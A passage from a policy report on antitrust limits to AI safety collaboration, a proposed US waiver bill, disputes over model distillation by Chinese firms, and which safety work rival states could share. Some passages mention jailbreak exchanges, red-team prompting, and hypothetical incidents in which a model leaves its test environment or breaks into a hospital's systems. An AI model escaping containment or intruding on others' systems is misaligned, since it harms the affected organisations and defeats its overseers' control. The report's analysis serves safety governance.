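OpenAI's charter could raise the same issue. The company promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and that consent might create an illegal agreement.

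### The US guidelines that disappeared

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones", within which the agencies would normally presume a project lawful. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes.

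The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and do not appear to have replaced them. Companies lost an official account of how the agencies would judge a collaboration, though the withdrawal didn't make any collaboration illegal. Felstead doubts that the safety zones would have helped frontier developers much. The research zone might have suited a project between two of them, since several others would remain outside, but it would have been less useful for one that included every leading developer.

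A 1993 law still offers some protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research and to bodies that develop standards. Participants that notify the agencies might have to pay only for customers' actual losses, instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks the law would probably cover shared red-teaming methods and benchmarks. But it expressly excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so it offers little help with an agreed pause.

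A company can also describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask for a business review. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable answer states only the department's present intention. An unclear answer could leave the company worse off than before it asked, and Felstead suggests this is one reason AI developers had not used the procedure.

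### What changes in the European Union

EU law has a similar structure. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, but it exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. Unlike in the United States, companies can try to justify any kind of agreement this way, though they rarely succeed with price-fixing or limits on output.

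The EU still has official safety zones. Its 2023 regulation on joint research exempts competitors whose combined share of the relevant markets is at most 25%, provided all partners have full access to the results. Competitors with a larger share must show that their project meets the four conditions. An agreement loses the exemption if it stops a partner from doing its own research in unrelated fields or, with a few exceptions, limits output.

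The European Commission's guidelines on standards focus more on how a group works than on how large it is. A standard normally raises no problem if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the process is transparent, companies are free to ignore it, and those who want to use it can do so on fair terms. A safety test that three developers wrote in private and then pressured everyone else to adopt would be unlikely to meet these conditions.

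The EU is stricter about exchanges of information. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the Commission's acting competition chief, speaking about pricing software, stressed that the Commission does not need to prove a formal agreement. Evidence that rivals coordinated in practice, or exchanged information, can be enough. An AI company that privately told its competitors when it planned to release a model could therefore face enforcement action even if they promised nothing in return.

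In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to the companies' work on a standard filler neck for the exhaust-cleaning fluid, on the fluid's quality or on shared dosing software. AI developers could likewise build a common jailbreak test, but they could not agree to offer no stronger safeguards than the test required.

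EU competition law applies to conduct that affects the European market, wherever the companies are based. If OpenAI and France's Mistral set up a sharing scheme, a US waiver would not protect either of them from EU enforcement. Where US and EU rules differ, the scheme would have to meet the stricter one. In practice, the companies would share technical findings but not commercial plans, and each would decide independently how to use the findings.

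### The dispute over a waiver

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the US government to help AI companies discuss safety, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Three days later, Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also saw no need to wait for an exemption.

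The two companies may have had different activities in mind. OpenAI can probably discuss jailbreaks and common tests with rivals under existing law, but Amodei also wanted developers to agree to limit unchecked progress, which is much closer to restricting output.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought such companies wanted barriers against new competitors. Regulation can keep out small companies that cannot afford to comply, and an exemption can let the large ones compete less with each other, so together they could leave the leading developers with little competition.

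Ferguson's warning applies much better to a joint slowdown than to a shared list of jailbreaks. Such a list does little to keep newcomers out unless they cannot get it. Other officials drew a similar distinction. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, also suggested that existing law left enough room for it.

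Woodward offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said on 17 September that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The government was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information to cover AI. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators by 7 October. He described their request as a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than Amodei's "narrow waiver".

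On 18 September, before the government had settled its position, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against the companies that make them. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they object to rivals who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Their objection is similar to the Supreme Court's objection to the engineers' argument in 1978.

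The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly welcomed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and senior employees of several developers had signed a statement in July about the competitive pressure against slowing down alone. But welcoming a proposal is different from agreeing to carry it out.

The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate case in which consumers accused Google of holding back innovation in search. The judge dismissed the claims because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. ChatGPT subscribers could find it just as hard to prove that they would otherwise have had a better model by now.

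### The Banks-Schiff bill

News reports describe Senators Banks and Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) as a way for AI companies to share information about threats. The bill would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the danger and the planned restriction.

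The exemption covers dangers such as help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and theft or distillation of models by China and a few other countries. It would not protect banks that wanted to share information about biased lending software.

To prevent abuse, the bill requires companies to act in good faith and almost entirely for security, and to be able to prove this in court. A company that receives information must use it only for security and have internal controls to limit other uses. The bill's permission to share does not cover price-fixing, market division, boycotts or exchanges of information about prices and costs.

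The bill is less strict about agreements to delay than Ferguson's warning implies it should be. Companies would have to notify the government but would not need its approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length for a delay. The notice would stay secret, so smaller competitors and customers might not know an agreement exists. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the department showed that the agreement was likely to increase the risks overall.

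A 2015 law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, already has an antitrust exemption for sharing data about cyberattacks.

| | 2015 law | Banks-Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|
| What companies may share | Signs of cyber threats, defensive measures and related help | Information and help concerning listed AI dangers |
| Agreements to delay AI models | Not covered | Allowed after written notice |
| Exchanges about future competitive plans | Expressly excluded | Not on the list of exclusions |
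| Protection from other lawsuits over sharing | Yes, if companies follow the law's rules | No |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force until 11 December | Not yet law |

The 2015 law fits some AI threats better than others. If hackers tried to steal a model's weights, developers could exchange the hackers' web addresses and methods. The law fits a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon less well, because it concerns threats to computer systems and the information on them. It also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms of use, which might rule out some cases of distillation through ordinary accounts.

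Neither measure was certain to continue as of early December. Congress has extended the 2015 law only to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November.

The Banks-Schiff bill may depend on the same legislation. Claims Journal reported in September, citing one unnamed person, that lawmakers had added it to a defence bill. This is hard to confirm because a Senate committee had finished its version of the defence bill in June, and the House had passed its own on 22 July, the day before Banks and Schiff introduced their bill. In June, Representative Bob Latta had proposed very similar wording for the House version, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee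 Print 119–33* (2026), but it is unclear whether the House adopted it.

Members of Congress were still pressing for other additions to the defence bill in late November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). No final text appears to have been published by early December, so companies cannot yet rely on the exemption.

### Has the law stopped companies from sharing?

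Companies worried about antitrust law well before the 2026 dispute. Anthropic asked the government for guidance on safety coordination in 2024, and the Frontier Model Forum built its sharing agreement partly to stay within the law. Just Security argued that fear of breaking antitrust law had kept US companies from working together against distillation. But Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already working together against it. The companies may have shared less than they wanted to, but the law had not stopped them from sharing.

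Developers have also exchanged jailbreaks, tested each other's models and discussed a joint standards body, all without a waiver. In Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, an antitrust lawyer argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Legal risk has probably made sharing slower and narrower, since lawyers must check each exchange, but it explains the lack of a binding agreement to pause much better than it explains the limits on sharing.

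Companies have also been slow to do things that carry almost no antitrust risk, such as copying the best parts of each other's published safety frameworks or, in Google's case, disclosing Gemini's intrusions. Fear of bad publicity, lawsuits from victims and losing trade secrets explains these delays better than competition law does.

Some supporters of the Banks-Schiff bill seem to suspect this too. In a statement published by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent". If Congress passes the exemption and the Forum's members share no more than before, competition law was probably not what held them back.

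Without waiting for Congress, AI companies could ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan, such as exchanging jailbreaks found in unreleased models, with release dates and test scores removed. A favourable answer would not bind private plaintiffs or the European Commission, but it would make it harder for a company to cite US regulators as its reason for not sharing.

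## Collaboration between firms in rival states

The Banks-Schiff bill lists theft and distillation of AI models by China among the dangers that companies could fight together. American developers may therefore get legal protection for joint defense against Chinese rivals before they find a safe way to collaborate with those rivals. They have reason to look for a safe way, since attackers anywhere can misuse a model built in either country.

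*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which organisations pursue the same goal in parallel, from collaboration, in which they work together. Most safety cooperation between American and Chinese developers is coordination.

### What connects developers in the two countries

Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had also approached other Chinese companies. MLex (2025) reported that more Chinese companies, including MiniMax, appeared on the list in February 2025. By late 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories had published its promised framework.

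Most leading Chinese developers made their commitments at home instead. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Some of the wording is so close to Seoul's that Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired it. Both groups promised to red-team their models and to be open about what the models can and can't do. The Chinese text goes further on protecting data and infrastructure, and includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects. But the Chinese commitments don't focus on Seoul's central idea, that companies should set red lines and decide in advance what to do if a model crosses one.

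The alliance works under the guidance of China's industry ministry, so companies may find its pledges harder to ignore than purely private ones. The alliance's 2019 and 2020 recommendations became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

In July 2025 a think tank under the ministry presented an expanded version of the promises that added international cooperation and protection against frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asked whether China's recent steps were mostly talk. A reader objected in a comment on AI Frontiers that, that same month, DeepSeek and other signatories had disclosed how they were carrying out the original promises. Foreign developers could learn from such disclosures if the companies described their methods in enough detail to copy.

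Some Chinese organisations have published more technical work. Also in July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own models, and the consultancy Concordia AI released a risk framework that does contain red lines. The laboratory then tested recent models for seven kinds of danger. None crossed a red line, but most reached the lower warning level for persuasion and manipulation. In September, DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in the journal *Nature*. It rated the model alone about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer with the extra risk controls that DeepSeek runs on its own service.

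Scientists have closer contact than companies do. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country, though most of their papers have no foreign co-author. Chinese and Western researchers also meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety and sign joint statements, and their meeting in Venice recommended research on verifying claims about AI systems. Professors can take ideas home from these meetings but can't commit companies to using them.

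| Link | What happens | Do firms exchange anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Three Chinese companies made the same promises as Western ones | No, they act in parallel |
| Chinese industry commitments | 17 companies made similar promises at home | Not with foreign firms |
| Published frameworks and tests | Each side can read what the other publishes | Only through publication |
| Expert dialogues | Scientists discuss risks and sign statements | No, the exchange is mainly between academics |
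| Open-source software | Western firms reuse DeepSeek's engineering code | Yes, but without any agreement |

China also has a counterpart to the national AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, while the government's immediate priority remained economic growth through AI. The association could give foreign institutes a contact in China, but this contact would be between public bodies, so Chinese developers would still learn nothing directly from American ones.

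### The dispute over distillation

American developers exchange information with one another about Chinese companies, as a defence against them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai observed that the Forum, founded to advance safety research, was now also used for sharing this information.

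In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies on political topics that would pass Chinese censorship | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, and account data that led to specific researchers |
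| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use and computer vision | Account data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Account data, and timing that matched its public product plans |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths, and it redirected almost half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

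Collaboration seems to have helped Anthropic's investigations. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms and could support its conclusions. This is the intended benefit of sharing threat information, but the evidence covers only sharing among American firms.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA named six Chinese companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu (under its international name, Z.AI) to the three Anthropic had named. Their advisory, as described in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, alleges that by mid-2026 Zhipu had collected billions of tokens of output from American models, including GPT-5.5. When an American company blocked one route, operators switched to another automatically. Sharing had apparently not stopped distillation by then, but may have slowed it or made it more expensive.

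Outsiders can't check most of this, because the American companies hold the account records. The agencies were also cautious about who was responsible, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day as baseless. In the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry calls distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use. It accuses Washington of double standards, saying that American developers' own reports describe distilling Chinese models. It also accuses Washington of using security agencies to protect a monopoly, and threatens countermeasures if the United States uses the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says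 US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*.

The ministry is right that distillation is common and often legitimate, and Anthropic accepts this. But American companies object mainly to the fake accounts and resellers, which the ministry's reply doesn't address, though it does criticise the geographical restrictions that such accounts get around. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a company may refuse to sell to a whole country, which sharing safety findings could not settle.

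Anthropic also argues that distillation is a safety problem because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that a White House memo in April made a related point about lost guardrails. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic's post contains no test of it. A third-party evaluator could run the same jailbreaks on models that Chinese companies allegedly distilled and on similar models that the same companies trained without copying. If both groups failed equally often, the missing safeguards would have more to do with how the companies finish their models than with distillation.

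Defences against distillation can also get in the way of safety testing. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts that come from many accounts and concentrate on a narrow ability. A red team's prompts can look similar. PRISM Eval, for example, sent about 27,000 hostile prompts to a copy of a single airport chatbot. The US agencies suggested that companies secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers while informing legitimate researchers. If Anthropic did this and mistook a Chinese laboratory for a distiller, the laboratory could unknowingly publish wrong results about Claude's safety.

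### What laws and company rules prevent

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. American developers can download the models that DeepSeek and Zhipu publish and test them as much as they like. A mutual testing deal like the one OpenAI and Anthropic discussed would therefore give a Chinese developer access it can't buy, but give its American partner little it couldn't already get. An American company that wanted such a deal would first have to make an exception to its own rules.

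US export controls are a further obstacle. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, so other companies need a licence to send it American goods, software or technology. The controls generally don't apply to freely available information. OpenAI could publish a defence against jailbreaks and Zhipu could use it, but OpenAI's engineers might need a licence to explain the same defence in a private call. The law therefore makes it easier to publish safety work than to share it privately, which suits general methods but not a working jailbreak that nobody has fixed.

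Chinese law restricts such exchanges too. Since 2021, companies that make network products have had to report security flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. Nobody may tell a foreign organisation other than the product's maker about an undisclosed flaw. If these rules cover jailbreaks, which isn't clear, Alibaba could tell Anthropic about a jailbreak that works on Claude but couldn't warn OpenAI that it might also work on ChatGPT. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange depends on such warnings.

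A report that helps a developer repair a model is also useful to an intelligence service that wants to attack it. An American company that sent a jailbreak to a Chinese developer would have to assume that the Chinese government might see it. Chinese companies have a similar worry, since Anthropic passes technical data about distillation to "relevant authorities" as well as to other developers.

Chip controls affect safety work less directly. They don't stop engineers from comparing safety tests, but they make each government more likely to treat a safety proposal from the other as a way to gain or keep a lead. Washington has licensed some sales to China, such as Nvidia's H200. But on 16 November 2026 it tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from using more advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule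 took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

### Open release or restricted access

Developers in the two countries also tend to disagree about how to release a model safely. Anthropic argues that if companies publish distilled models, dangerous abilities will spread beyond any government's control. The Chinese government encourages open release and says this shares AI's benefits with poorer countries. Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and change the model, and it has published the weights of later models too.

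Releasing models for download fits awkwardly with Zhipu's promise in Seoul not to deploy a model if its safeguards can't keep the risk acceptable. A company that discovers a danger after release can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

Open release also makes shared warnings less effective. Suppose a jailbreak works in 40% of attempts, and a warning from another company leads to a fix that cuts this to 5%. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, every user gets the fix. If half of all use is on old copies that nobody updates, the average success rate falls only to (40% + 5%) ÷ 2 = 22.5%. Attackers can beat that average by keeping an old copy, on which the jailbreak still works in 40% of attempts.

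Restricted access has its own disadvantages. Outsiders need the developer's permission to test the model, and customers can lose access overnight, as Anthropic's did for two weeks in June 2026. With an open-weight model, researchers in any country can look for faults and repair them without asking. For models that add little to what an attacker can already do, the advantages of open weights probably outweigh the risks. For a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, restricted access is safer, because a developer that misjudges the risk can't take back open weights.

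### Which safety work rivals could share

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets.

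They ask whether any proposed cooperation on AI safety could push forward the most advanced AI abilities worldwide, help a rival catch up or get ahead, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. The table gives their ratings for four areas of work.

| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps a rival | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
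|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification (ways to check claims about an AI system) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure (shared software and computing power) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

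Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on protocols and verification than on evaluations and infrastructure. They don't rank the areas within each pair or try to compare benefits. Their ratings are judgements they made in April 2025, before the distillation dispute and the break-ins of 2026.

A common definition of an AI incident is a good test case for low-risk collaboration. American and Chinese developers could agree to record whether a model left its test environment, whether it reached anyone else's system, and how staff stopped it. Writing this list would not make any model more capable, help either side catch up, or reveal anything about a particular model. The main risk is that one country might push for a definition that suits its own companies, for example by leaving out downloaded models. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that companies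 and states have used standards for their own advantage, though they consider Chinese misuse of the standards process an exception.

Exchanging completed incident reports is riskier than agreeing on a blank form, because the reports can reveal how capable an unreleased model is. The companies would have to decide which details to leave out.

Suppose an American and a Chinese developer jointly tested how well their models can attack a power grid. A realistic test would need details of how real grids work, which neither government would want the other to have. The developers would also show each other how to get the best performance out of a model, and might learn more from these methods than from the results. The test would give both a target to train towards, and if they exchanged access to unreleased models, each could try to copy or tamper with the other's. This proposal does badly on at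 least three of the four questions, and worse than the general rating for evaluations suggests.

Other evaluations are much safer to share. The two companies could test whether chatbots give false medical advice in Chinese and English, which would require native speakers of both languages but wouldn't involve military secrets. They could also work on general problems, such as how to tell whether a model's training data included the test questions. Evaluations vary too much for collaboration on them to be accepted or rejected as a whole. The same is true of infrastructure, since two developers can share testing software without sharing a data centre.

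### The governments' incident channel

In the latest official contacts, Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held the first session of a new AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where Beijing writes "AI". Neither passage defines an incident, which could cause more trouble than the difference in terms.

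In November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. The next session was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent has also said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the meeting includes this.

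Companies have no announced role in these contacts between governments. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* listed mistrust, competition and the lack of private-sector involvement among the reasons to doubt that the alert system would work. As of mid-November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

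The gap matters because developers usually find out about an incident first. If a Chinese company's model broke into an American hospital's computer systems during a test, the company would have to tell its government, which would have to decide that the case was serious enough to report. The US Treasury would then have to find the right people at the hospital and at American developers that run similar tests. In July, Anthropic began checking its own tests two or three days after OpenAI's public disclosure. A warning that passes through two governments could easily take longer, and officials might remove technical details that developers need.

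The governments could shorten the route by letting each developer name a safety contact and by agreeing that a short warning to those contacts does not break either country's export or security laws. The warning might contain only the kind of test, the weakness in its containment and the date. Until they do, a Chinese developer that wants to warn American ones quickly has to tell everyone at once, as OpenAI did in July.
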